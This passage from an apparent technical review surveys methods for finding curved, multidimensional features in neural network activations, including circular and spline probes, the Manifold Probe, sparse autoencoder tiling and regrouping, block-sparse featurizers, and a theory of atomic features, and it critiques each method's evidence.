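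At 64 coordinates, the MLP was barely better than the linear probe, so comparing the two would have missed the code. The successful onion probe used an MLP to read the largest token, subtracted that token at the right scale, and repeated the process. A nonlinear probe may need roughly the right procedure, not just more hidden units.

The onion intervention also worked on the largest networks, which had separate linear subspaces for each position, so its success alone does not establish an onion code. The failure of both linear interventions is stronger evidence, because those methods could find linear codes in small networks. When the researchers trained networks of the same size without feeding back their outputs, swapping pairs worked 95 per cent of the time and the onion intervention only 41 per cent. Without that feedback, a network can't peel off one token at a time.

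This code suits sequences that a network reads back in a fixed order, and the researchers did not test for it in transformers.

### Fitting a circle or a spline

If the researcher expects a particular shape, the probe can aim for it. Engels and colleagues used a circular probe for weekdays and months. They first reduced the activation vectors to their top five principal components, because a linear map from thousands of coordinates could fit their 49 weekday prompts perfectly whatever the labels. They then chose the 2 × 5 matrix P that minimised

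Σ ‖P·yᵢ − (cos(2πjᵢ/7), sin(2πjᵢ/7))‖²,

where yᵢ holds the five components for prompt i and jᵢ is the number of its day. The angle of P·y gives the predicted day.

This choice fixes the target as a circle with the days equally spaced in calendar order. If the network arranges the days on an ellipse, P stretches it into a circle. If two days lie unusually close together, this appears only as prediction error. The probe therefore shows that a circle can be read out, but not that the underlying shape is a circle.

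A better test uses values left out of the fit. Engels and colleagues took the plane of the top two components for the seven day names in Mistral 7B and projected phrases such as "very late on Monday" onto it. Phrases with "late" shifted towards the next day, and phrases with "early" shifted towards the previous one.

Wurgaft and colleagues ran cubic splines, which are cubic curves joined smoothly at a series of points, through the averages for each value in a space of 64 principal components. For weekdays and months, they used a periodic spline, which forms a smooth closed loop, and took each value's angle in the top two components as its coordinate. For letters and ages, they used an open spline and took each value's place in the order as its coordinate.

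A spline allows uneven spacing and any smooth shape, but the researcher still has to decide whether the curve should form a closed loop. Averaging over inputs with the same value removes all variation among them, including the differences in intensity that turn the weekday circle into a cone. These splines also passed through every average, so a perfect fit was guaranteed and the curves followed any noise in the averages.

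The ages task had about ten prompts per age. Suppose neighbouring ages are really 0.1 apart, and each of the 64 components has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per prompt. Noise in the averages then adds 0.128 to the squared distance between neighbours, so the measured distance is 0.37, nearly four times the true one. A smoothing penalty, or more prompts per value, would reduce this error.

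Wurgaft and colleagues found a correlation of 0.999 between distances along the curve for ages and distances along a similar curve through the model's output probabilities. But a high correlation may not reveal whether noise has distorted the distances. Distances along two curves through the same ordered values correlate strongly whenever the steps between values are fairly even, and noise of a constant size makes the steps more even.

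### Linear field probing

Sometimes a network may represent a whole function for each input, such as the probability of every possible value of an unknown quantity. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, call this a feature field and read it with a linear field probe. The probe has a separate weight vector w(z) for every value z, and its estimate of the function at z is

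F(z) = w(z)·x.

An ordinary linear probe has one weight vector, a single point in activation space. A field probe has a weight vector for each value z of the concept, and these vectors trace out a copy of the space of values, such as a curve for dates or a loop for times of day.

Yocum and colleagues prove that the geometry of this copy determines which functions a linear readout can produce. In the formula, each coordinate of w(z) is a function of z, and the activation vector x only sets how much each coordinate contributes to the sum. If the weight vectors for the weekdays lie on one circle, every readable function has the form a·cos(2πz/7) + b·sin(2πz/7), which has a single peak. The network could then represent "around Wednesday", but not "either Monday or Thursday", because the peak would fall between them. Adding a constant and two more circles, which the week goes around two and three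 times, would make every function of the seven days readable. Small components that look like ripples in a PCA plot may therefore matter for representing uncertainty.

Researchers choose a grid of values and train one probe for each. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) does this with a language model's activations for normal distributions with a standard deviation of 100 and nine different means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. It tests whether the probes separate the means, whether neighbouring probes have similar weights, and whether interpolating between probes works for the means in between. The probes passed all three tests, and the paper concludes that the model represents the mean linearly as a field.

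Similar weights are weak evidence by themselves, because neighbouring means produce similar activations and probes trained on similar data tend to be similar. Interpolation is a stronger test if the intermediate values were held out of training.

### The Manifold Probe

The methods so far require the researcher to choose the target, such as the year or a pair of waves. Modell's Manifold Probe, from May 2026, learns which functions of a concept are linearly readable. Given activation vectors xᵢ with concept values zᵢ, it looks for a function f, weights w and a constant b that minimise

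Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂∫f″(z)² dz.

The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect but useless solution. The second term penalises large weights and the third penalises bends in f. After finding the best function, the method searches for the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on.

These functions trace the manifold if the activation vector is x = φ(z) + η, where φ(z) is the point on the manifold and η is everything else and is independent of z. If we ignore the penalties, the best f(z) for any given weights w is the average prediction over all inputs with the value z. This average equals w·φ(z) plus a constant, so each function is a projection of the manifold onto one direction. On the ideal weekday circle, the method would find the cosine and sine waves, but not the day's number.

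A second regression finds the direction uₖ that goes with each function fₖ. It is the average of fₖ(zᵢ)(xᵢ − x̄), where x̄ is the mean activation vector. The fitted manifold is then

φ̂(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

To make the search practical, Modell writes f as a weighted sum of many short spline pieces. For fixed penalties, the best weights solve an eigenvalue problem. In practice, the method alternates between two regressions. One predicts the current f from the activations, and the other fits the spline pieces to the current prediction. This lets the method set both penalty strengths from the data.

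Modell applied the method to the release dates of songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 in Llama 2 7B, using the last token of strings such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody". The most readable function was almost exactly the year in every layer, which agrees with Gurnee and Tegmark. The probe also found other functions that generalised to held-out works, so the year was only one linear projection of a curved representation. The number of readable functions and their accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Adding points from the fitted curve to the activations moved the model's answers towards a chosen year, at least in the earlier layers.

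To interpret the functions, Modell rotated the first five from layer 16 so that each was close to zero over most of the range. The rotated functions had R² values between 0.34 and 0.44 on held-out works, and Modell reports that they approximately separate the decades. Rotating a few smooth waves this way tends to produce evenly spaced bumps whatever the concept, so the separation does not show that the model represents decades as units.

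For 17,381 places in the United States, the most readable function scored higher than either latitude or longitude. After rotation, many of the top 32 functions were each concentrated on a single state. Gurnee and Tegmark's worry about countries applies here too, because either a finely folded map or a set of state labels could produce such functions.

The method also requires the concept to be independent of everything else in the input. Songs, films and books are not spread evenly over time, so the fitted curve for dates may partly reflect differences between media. Gurnee and Tegmark found a related problem in the same model. When they trained a date probe without one of the less common media, the probe's error on that medium rose from 0.224 to 0.305.

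### How the fits fail

A probe can fit almost any shape to a concept that has too few values. Suppose a circular probe uses five principal components that all separate the seven days of the week. After subtracting the mean, a target with seven values has six degrees of freedom, and the components can match five of them. Even if we assign the days to places on the circle at random, the probe will explain 5/6 (83 per cent) of the variance on average. With five components, it would explain 45 per cent for twelve months and 5 per cent for a hundred years. Using only two components lowers the result for days of the week to 33 per cent. A better test is to fit the probe to six days and predict the seventh.

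The wording or visual style of the inputs can also affect the fit. Wurgaft and colleagues used one sentence template for each task, so their curves may include features of that sentence. Gurnee and Tegmark found that their probes were less accurate when ten random tokens preceded a place's name or the name was in capitals, but that asking for the place's location made little difference. When Kutluozen and colleagues trained a probe on DINOv3 using one drawing style and tested it on another, the average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. Researchers can check for this by fitting a curve to one template and testing it on several others.

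Overfitting is hard to avoid when each activation vector has thousands of coordinates. Llama 2 7B has 4,096, so even the nearly 15,000 works in Modell's training set provided fewer than four examples per coordinate. Modell suggests using tens of thousands of examples for the largest models, or applying PCA first if there are fewer. However, PCA can discard a concept that accounts for little of the variance.

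*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that probe accuracy also depends on the penalty, the optimiser, class balance and how researchers split the data. The baseline needs the same care as the main result. In the DINOv3 experiments, the untrained network's R² rose from 0.33 with a fixed penalty on the probe's weights to 0.66 when Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation.

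## Finding curved features with sparse autoencoders

Probes and fitted curves can find only concepts that a researcher has already thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but each of its atoms is a single direction, so it needs several atoms to represent a circle. Researchers therefore have to work out which atoms to group, then check that the group represents one feature rather than several.

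### A test for irreducible features

Engels and colleagues treat the weekday circle as one irreducible feature because rotating and shifting the axes cannot split it into simpler parts, a and b. They call a feature separable if its parts are independent, meaning p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), and a mixture if its parts never occur together, as with separate directions for different breeds of dog.

Real activations rarely meet either definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two indices to measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations:

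S = min Σ p(a, b) log[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]

Mutual information is zero when knowing a doesn't help predict b, so a low index suggests two separate features. For a feature in a plane, the index is the lowest mutual information found across 1,000 angles, with the points sorted into a 40 × 40 grid at each angle. The grid has 1,600 cells, so a feature with only a few hundred points can look irreducible by chance.

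The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin, straight band:

M = max P(|v·f + c| < ε × root mean square of (v·f + c))

Here f is the feature's value, v and c set the direction and position of the band, and ε is 0.1. A high index suggests that a simpler feature accounts for many of the points. Points spread evenly around a circle score about 22 per cent. The seven weekdays score 29 per cent, because a band can cover two of the seven. Three equally common dog breeds at the corners of a triangle score 67 per cent.

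### Clustering atoms by direction

Engels and colleagues expected the atoms for one circle to point in similar directions. If an autoencoder used only two atoms for the plane of the circle, nearly every point would need both. Training penalises active atoms, so the autoencoder should instead learn many atoms, each close to one part of the circle. Their search has three steps:

1. Cluster the atoms by the cosine similarity of their directions.
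2. For each cluster, run the autoencoder on many activation vectors, set every atom outside the cluster to zero, and rebuild the vectors. Skip inputs that activate no atom in the cluster.
3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt vectors and calculate both indices in the planes of components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. Average the results and rank the clusters by S × (1 − M).

They first tried the clustering on artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes and recovered both almost exactly. They then sorted about 25,000 atoms from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters. The circles for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

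These ranks are weaker evidence than they seem because the researchers had already found the three circles by eye, looking through plots of about 500 clusters. The ranks also depend on how the two indices are combined. They were 8, 105 and 12 under another reasonable method.

The autoencoder for Mistral 7B had 65,536 atoms, too many for the same clustering method. The researchers linked each atom to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the 2,700 clusters and again found the days and months, but no other clear examples. "Weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

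Engels and colleagues were unsure why they found so few multidimensional features. They might have failed to recognise some high-scoring clusters, most of these features might need more than two dimensions, the clustering might be too weak, or the features might be rare. Their evidence that the model uses the weekday and month circles comes from separate patching experiments.

The weekday circle shows one way the clustering can fail. With one atom per day, neighbouring atoms have a similarity of 0.62, so a cutoff of 0.5 links all seven into a ring. With four atoms, pointing along u, −u, v and −v, every similarity is 0 or −1, so no links form. In a real model, the weekday atoms may share a component, which would raise all the similarities. But the search is generally more likely to find circles that the autoencoder has divided among many atoms.

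### Why an autoencoder divides a circle

An autoencoder's activations can't be negative, so it needs at least three atoms to cover a circle centred on zero, or four if it uses a pair for each axis. With four atoms, a typical point on a circle of radius 1 needs two of them, and their activations add up to 1.27 on average. With 24 evenly spaced atoms, the nearest one alone reproduces a point with an average squared error of 0.6 per cent, and its activation is close to 1. Dividing the circle among more atoms therefore reduces the sparsity penalty, whether that penalty is based on the number of active atoms or their total activation.

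Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that an autoencoder could use dozens of atoms to represent a circle before the benefit levelled off. Atoms used for a common circle are unavailable for rarer features. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features, because it kept using more atoms for a single common manifold.

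This may not happen in practice. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the benefit levelled off at about two atoms per dimension. They regard a varying distance as more realistic, since features vary in intensity.

The encoder probably explains the difference. In the autoencoders they tested, an atom activates when a weighted sum of the inputs passes a threshold. In a plane, the points that activate it lie on one side of a straight line. A line can cut a short arc off a single circle, but if the active side includes a point at distance 0.5 from the center, it also includes every point at distance 2 within 75 degrees on either side. A TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest activations, can divide the plane by angle instead. This fits Bhalla and colleagues' maps of the space around the weekdays, where TopK autoencoders separated the days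 by angle and standard ones separated them by straight lines.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for tightly packed atoms in Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Gemma 2. Few atoms had a near-identical neighbour. In some autoencoders, between 10 and 100 atoms had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined, those neighbours were never active. This is evidence only against autoencoders dividing a curved feature very finely, because a circle needs about 26 evenly spaced atoms before neighbours reach 0.97. The search would miss a circle of seven atoms, one for each weekday.

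### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways for an autoencoder to represent a manifold that lies in a flat subspace of k dimensions. In capture, the same group of at most k atoms reproduces every point. In shattering, different atoms cover different regions, with little overlap. In dilution, several atoms are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. They call both shattering and dilution "tiling."

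| | Atoms in the group | Atoms active at one point | Relation between atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | At most k | The whole group | Active together |
| Shattering | Many more than k | One or a few | Rarely active together |
| Dilution | Many more than k | Several, overlapping with those nearby | Mixed |

They also prove a condition for capturing a manifold. Suppose that k atoms span exactly the manifold's subspace, and that no two atoms in the dictionary have a dot product larger than 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. If the reconstruction error is small, an ideal decoder will then reproduce the whole manifold from those k atoms with a similarly small error. The limit is 1/3 for a circle (k = 2) and 1/5 for a helix (k = 3).

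The theorem does not show that training will find such atoms. Its ideal decoder can also use negative amounts of an atom, which ordinary sparse autoencoders can't. Two atoms used only in positive amounts can reproduce at most 75 per cent of the variance of a circle centred on zero. Three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart can reproduce all of it, but their overlap of 0.5 breaks the theorem's limit.

Bhalla and colleagues tested these ideas on artificial data built from eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six versions of each shape, for 48 in total, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every input was the sum of points from four of these 48 shapes. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 atoms on 2 million inputs, allowing between 3 and 25 active atoms.

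To measure capture, they picked atoms one at a time, always taking the one whose direction explained the most remaining variance. They kept only the chosen atoms' activations and measured how much of the shape's variance these reproduced. As they allowed more active atoms, the autoencoders moved from shattering to capture, and then to dilution.

The best number of active atoms was less clear. The capture score peaked at about 4, while the statistical grouping described below gave the cleanest groups at about 8 to 16. The higher range makes more sense, because the shapes need 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four shapes at once takes ten or eleven atoms. The benchmark is also fairly easy, because the 48 subspaces need about 126 dimensions in total and would almost fit without superposition, although their random placement makes them overlap.

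### Dilution in Llama 3.1 8B

The same researchers trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B: standard, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active atoms, though Matryoshka autoencoders also arrange their atoms in nested groups. Each autoencoder had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms and was trained on 500 million tokens.

None of the autoencoder types captured the manifolds compactly. The variance explained, averaged over autoencoders and concepts such as colours, temperatures, ages and dates, kept rising well after the number of atoms passed the manifold's dimension. Individual atoms reproduced local patches of the manifold, and adding more atoms gradually filled in the shape. Bhalla and colleagues concluded that current autoencoders dilute manifolds.

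Some of the atoms for years responded to a particular last digit and were active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. An atom that responds to every year ending in 7 covers a single patch on a circle of digits, but separate points on a timeline. The "years" manifold may therefore combine two features, and nobody has shown that its atoms should form a single group.

Tiling could also explain why autoencoders trained on the same activations learn different atoms. A continuous circle has no natural starting point, so two autoencoders could divide it in different places and reconstruct it equally well. Bhalla and colleagues found that individual atoms matched poorly across autoencoders, but their activations matched well on points from a particular manifold.

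*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reports a related pattern across random seeds. Atoms that differed from run to run still fell within reproducible low-dimensional subspaces. Tiling would produce this pattern, but the unstable atoms individually contributed little to reconstruction and often responded to rare surface forms, so many of them may be unrelated to curved concepts.

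### Regrouping atoms by when they are active

If several atoms share a manifold, the pattern of when they are active should reveal the group. Bhalla and colleagues record each atom as sₐ = 1 when it is active and −1 when it is not, and then fit a pairwise Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jₐᵦsₐsᵦ + Σ hₐsₐ)

The term hₐ accounts for how often atom a is active. The coupling Jₐᵦ measures how the states of atoms a and b depend on each other when all the other atoms are fixed. It is positive if the two atoms tend to be active together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent given the rest.

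The researchers fit the model by predicting each atom's state from the states of all the others, with a penalty on the couplings. A standard community-detection algorithm then finds groups of atoms with strong couplings, whether positive or negative. As a final check, the researchers apply PCA to each group's activations and look for a few components that stand out. The method is demanding because 32,768 atoms have 537 million possible couplings.

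Suppose 1 per cent of tokens are weekdays, with each day equally common. One atom is active for every weekday, and seven others are each active for one day. The correlation between the Tuesday and Thursday atoms is only −0.0014, because both are almost always inactive. But among weekday tokens, the Thursday atom is active one time in seven overall and never when the Tuesday atom is. The Ising model accounts for the general weekday atom, so it can give the pair a strong negative coupling. Cosine similarity would not detect the connection, because the Tuesday and Thursday directions have a similarity of −0.22. It would also not detect captured manifolds, whose atoms may be perpendicular.

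Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring the relation between atoms, using the three most relevant atoms for each of colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one atom is active when another is) separated the three concepts most clearly, while cosine similarity and ordinary correlation did not separate them. The test used only nine atoms, which the researchers had selected using labels, and it does not show that the Ising model is better than the much simpler co-activation measure.

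An earlier paper, *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024), also found that atoms with similar directions are not always the most closely related. It looked for atoms related to weddings in an autoencoder for a small Gemma model. Comparing the atoms' effects on the model's output gave a more coherent group than comparing their directions, although the researchers judged by eye which atoms belonged.

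The Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias when applied without labels to one BatchTopK autoencoder. It also found a manifold nobody had been looking for, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues present this as a sign that the method can generate new hypotheses.

A group found this way still needs a causal test. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) adapted the method to attention heads and switched off each candidate group. In two ordinary language models, this damaged predictions more than switching off random groups of the same size. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, the selected group passed a statistical check, but switching it off *improved* predictions. This result doesn't directly test the groups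 of atoms from Llama, but it shows that a group that passes a statistical check may not have the function its members suggest.

### Misleading labels

Researchers often label atoms automatically, by having a language model describe the texts that activate each one. When atoms tile a manifold, each label can be correct for its own atom and still miss the concept that the atoms represent together. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives a mild example from the temperature manifold, where one atom is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another, at the opposite end, has a label about extreme heat. A reader could still guess that the two belong to one scale.

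Slant rhymes, which are words with similar but not identical endings, are much harder to recognise. In a language model, Goodfire found a curve of words arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from perfect rhymes such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor rhymes such as "wire". The autoencoder uses 23 atoms to reconstruct this curve, and none of their labels mentions rhyme or sound. Most describe spelling, such as words beginning with "Hor", "Mor" or "Dor". Others refer to human evolution, the sides of triangles and the boundaries between HTML tags.

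Some of the odd labels may be wrong, or the atoms may be active on the curve for reasons unrelated to rhyme. Either way, someone who read the labels one by one would be unlikely to discover the curve.

Bhalla and colleagues describe regrouping as "a workaround, not a solution". Many atoms respond to several unrelated things, which blurs the statistics. Dilution is the hardest case because its mixed couplings don't form clear groups. The problem begins in training, because an autoencoder is rewarded for accurate reconstruction with few active atoms but not for keeping a manifold's atoms together. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) develops block-sparse featurizers, which learn groups of directions from the start.

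## Learning subspaces instead of directions

A block-sparse featurizer learns directions in groups, or blocks. Each block spans a low-dimensional subspace, and the featurizer switches whole blocks on or off, so a circle can fit into one block instead of being spread over many separate directions. Thomas Fel, Matthew Kowal and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, introduced the method in *Structuring Sparsity* in June 2026, borrowing the principle from older statistical work on grouped variables.

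### From activation vector to blocks and back

The simplest version has four steps:

1. A linear encoder turns the activation vector x into G × b numbers, arranged as G blocks of b numbers each.
2. The featurizer calculates each block's norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.
3. It keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets all the others to zero.
4. A linear decoder multiplies each remaining number by its own learned direction and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂.

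Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise ‖x − x̂‖². When b = 1, the model is a TopK sparse autoencoder whose activations can be negative.

Suppose a block's two directions are the u and v of the weekday circle. Tuesday then has the code (0.62, 0.78) and Saturday has (−0.22, −0.97). Both codes have a norm of 1, which indicates that a weekday is present, and their position on the circle indicates which one. Rotating the two directions within their plane would change the codes but not the norms or the reconstruction. The individual coordinates therefore have no meaning by themselves, and researchers usually apply PCA to a block's output before plotting it.

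The ReLU in an ordinary sparse autoencoder would leave Tuesday's code unchanged but turn Saturday's into (0, 0). The block's two directions cover the whole plane without a ReLU, but would cover only a quarter of it with one.

The paper develops three variants. The vanilla version follows the steps above, with separate weights for the encoder and decoder. In the Grassmannian version, the directions within a block are perpendicular and have length 1, and the encoder reuses the decoder's directions, multiplied by a single learned scale factor. The Group Lasso version has no fixed k. It multiplies each block's code by max(1 − θ/norm, 0), which sets codes with norms below the threshold θ to zero and shrinks the rest. Training also penalises the sum of the norms.

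Counting active blocks has a statistical justification. Assume that each concept is present independently with probability π, that its code is then equally likely to fall anywhere in a ball of volume V, and that the noise has variance σ². For a fixed dictionary, the most probable code minimises

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² ln[(1 − π)V/π].

Using more coordinates inside an active block does not increase the penalty. But V usually grows with the block's number of dimensions, so activating a larger block is worthwhile only if it accounts for more of the activation vector.

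### Reconstruction and description length

The first test in the paper used artificial data. Each input was the sum of four shapes, out of 128 in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and the rest included circles, spheres and helices. For each shape, the researchers found the block whose activity best predicted its presence and measured how much of the shape's variance that block reproduced. The three variants averaged 93 to 97 per cent, close to the 99 per cent possible with the true subspaces. A sparse autoencoder reproduced about 53 per cent, even with as many atoms as the shape had dimensions. The data fit the method's assumptions exactly, so the test shows that training can find the blocks when they exist.

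The true features of the vision model DINOv3 are unknown. Reconstruction improved with more blocks, more active blocks and larger blocks, so it couldn't be used to identify the best design. The researchers first measured how much reconstruction accuracy matters by rounding the activations more and more coarsely before passing them to fixed linear probes. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely dropped until the R² of the rounded activations fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95 per cent of its accuracy.

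They then compared designs by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation vector at a chosen accuracy. The total covers the list of active blocks, their codes, the remaining error and a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary. Using blocks shortens the list. Choosing 16 of 8,192 three-dimensional blocks takes about 164 bits, compared with about 497 for choosing 48 of the same 24,576 directions individually.

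At an R² of 0.8, the Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions, and it beat single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. The advantage was less clear for the vanilla version, whose best block size ranged from one (a sparse autoencoder) to three. Results differed little between neighbouring block sizes, and the paper treats only the general benefit of blocks as reliable.

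### How many dimensions a block uses

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun allowed 16 dimensions per block in DINOv3 and found that the mean stable rank (usually defined as the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction) was between two and four. They conclude from this that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions.

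The number of dimensions a block uses depends heavily on the measure. By effective rank, the vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used roughly ten of their 16 dimensions. Stable rank can be much lower for the same block. For example, if one direction has a variance of 1 and the other fifteen have 0.15 each, the stable rank is 3.25 and the effective rank is 12. In a typical block, a few directions have much more variance than the rest, but the rest still have some.

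Some blocks have a clear interpretation. One responds to arches, and the position within the block changes smoothly from the foot of an arch to its top. To find blocks for lighting, the researchers rendered twelve 3D models with the sun in different positions. Regardless of the object, the norm of one block followed the amount of sunlight on it.

Earlier work on InceptionV1, an older image classifier, had found neurons that each respond to curves at a narrow range of angles, and sparse autoencoder atoms that fill most of the gaps between the neurons' ranges. A single 16-dimensional Grassmannian block was active for curves at every angle.

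As a curve rotates through 360 degrees, the block's output follows a closed path, which Fourier analysis splits into waves called harmonics. The harmonic that repeats once per turn accounted for 59 per cent of the variance, and those that repeat two and three times accounted for 18 and 12 per cent. The second harmonic has the same value for a curve and its 180-degree rotation, which may explain why some known neurons respond twice per turn.

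To check that the block had not created these waves, the researchers gave it inputs containing only the first wave and random noise. The second and third waves then held 0.04 per cent each. The harmonics therefore come from the network, but they may not be separate features. As with the weekdays, any ring of detectors with narrow, overlapping ranges produces waves at several frequencies, usually with less variance in the faster ones. The raw responses fit this pattern, with 44, 26, 17 and 7 per cent in the first four waves. A stricter test would compare these responses with those of an artificial ring of equally narrow detectors.

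### An independent test

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (August 2026) tested the Grassmannian version on similar artificial data, with 64 line segments and 64 other shapes, most of them curved. They used 256 three-dimensional blocks and kept four per input, which should have been close to ideal. They compared it with a sparse autoencoder that had the same number of parameters. They also regrouped the autoencoder's atoms after training in two ways, one of which, partial correlation, works much like the Ising couplings of Bhalla and colleagues.

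| Mean R² | Features occur independently | Features tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, no regrouping | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Regrouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Regrouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping closed about 70 per cent of the gap between the two methods when features were independent, and just over half when they were correlated. Regrouping relies on which atoms are active together, so it can merge two concepts that often coincide. Correlation did not affect the block-sparse featurizer's average.

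The score of 0.77 is well below the original 0.93 to 0.97. The original paper reported results from the best settings found in a search, which may explain some of the difference. But Jerpelea and Ananthram also found that, across ten training runs, some features split between two blocks, and which ones split varied from run to run. Each feature fitted into one block in at least one run, so none was inherently too hard to fit. Using anywhere from 128 to 512 blocks did not stop the splitting, and keeping eight blocks per input instead of four made every feature split.

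The two blocks usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of the same shape, unlike the atoms that tile a manifold, which cover different regions. Jerpelea and Ananthram do not fully understand why this happens. Their fix, Tournament Top-K, skips a block if it overlaps too much with a stronger block already chosen for that input. On the correlated data, it raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77 to 90 per cent.

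Blocks could also merge unrelated features. In some cases, one three-dimensional block contained three separate line segments. Mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions did not solve this, because features settled into blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there. It was also common for real vision models' features to be split across blocks. In DINOv3 and CLIP, the researchers had to remove several blocks at once to see the effect of removing one feature.

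### Other kinds of learned region

A mixture of factor analysers models each activation vector x as coming from one of many regions. Each region c has a centre μ_c and a few directions W_c, so x = μ_c + W_c z plus noise, where z gives the coordinates along those directions. This suits data in which one concept accounts for each vector, but it has no natural way to represent a vector that is the sum of a weekday feature and a language feature.

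A mixture of small autoencoders can reconstruct an activation vector as the sum of outputs from only a few of its autoencoders. Each autoencoder compresses the vector to a few numbers. The published version, SMixAE, uses a leaky rectifier, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero.

On the artificial shapes in *Structuring Sparsity*, the mixture of factor analysers recovered 38 per cent of the variance, or 88 per cent when its subspaces were added together. SMixAE recovered 71 per cent, or 85 per cent without its rectifier and with its parts selected by norm for each input. A team with a competing method made these comparisons, on data that suit that method.

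Bilinear autoencoders assume that a concept is a quadratic function of the activation vector, built from products such as (u·x)(v·x). On the weekday plane, (u·x)² + (v·x)² detects a weekday without specifying which one. Quadratic functions can also express the exclusive-or of two stored bits.

### The case for single directions

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend single directions. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, written as x = Az, where the M columns of A are the directions and z lists their strengths. No strength is negative, and at most K are above zero for any input. They also require that

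‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries,

where γ is a fixed positive number. This makes the strengths recoverable. If two different lists z and z′ gave the same representation, v = z − z′ would have at most 2K non-zero entries and Av would be zero, which the condition forbids.

Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem adds a richness condition. For every set of K features, there must be inputs that activate only features in that set, in enough different proportions that the activation patterns do not fit into a finite number of smaller flat subspaces. Any other dictionary of this kind that reproduces every representation exactly with K or fewer active directions must then be larger than the original. A smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least 2K active directions. They call the features of the original dictionary atomic.

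They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every atomic feature will still learn the most common ones, provided training gets close enough to the best possible reconstruction. This guarantee is weak, because if a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, quadrupling the dictionary's size only doubles the number of features it is certain to contain. In simulations, dictionaries did much better than the guarantee.

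To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They counted two atoms as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the 4,096-atom dictionaries, 73 per cent of atoms for Gemini and 69 per cent for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Matching atoms by when they were active gave 60 per cent for Gemini and 66 per cent for Nemotron. Dictionaries trained on different texts shared 26 to 59 per cent of their atoms, compared with at most 15 per cent of principal components.

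Broad features could also return after disappearing. In the Gemini model, a 512-atom dictionary had one atom for words beginning with "a". At 2,048 atoms, separate atoms for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over much of its role. At 131,072, the general atom was back alongside the specific ones. The temporary loss did not occur when the smaller autoencoders could use more atoms per input, so too strict a limit probably caused it.

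Peng and colleagues argue that curved shapes are compatible with this theory. For the 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31", they selected twelve month-related atoms and applied PCA to those atoms' activations alone. The plot reproduced the curved arrangement of the original embeddings. The same method reproduced the arrangement of 374 colours from eight colour-related atoms. Since the method ignores the atoms' directions, the shapes must come from the pattern of activations.

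This demonstration is weaker evidence than the persistence results. The researchers chose the atoms and filtered the colours after exploring the data, and they compared the plots by eye. Twelve atoms that merely tiled a continuous circle, with overlapping ranges around the year, would also produce a loop.

The theorems also do not cover many of the disputed cases. If every orientation of a curve had its own atomic feature, richness would require inputs in which any K of these features were active together, but a single curve has only one orientation. The recovery theorem assumes that active features can take any combination of strengths, but a position on a curve fixes the strengths of several overlapping atoms relative to each other.

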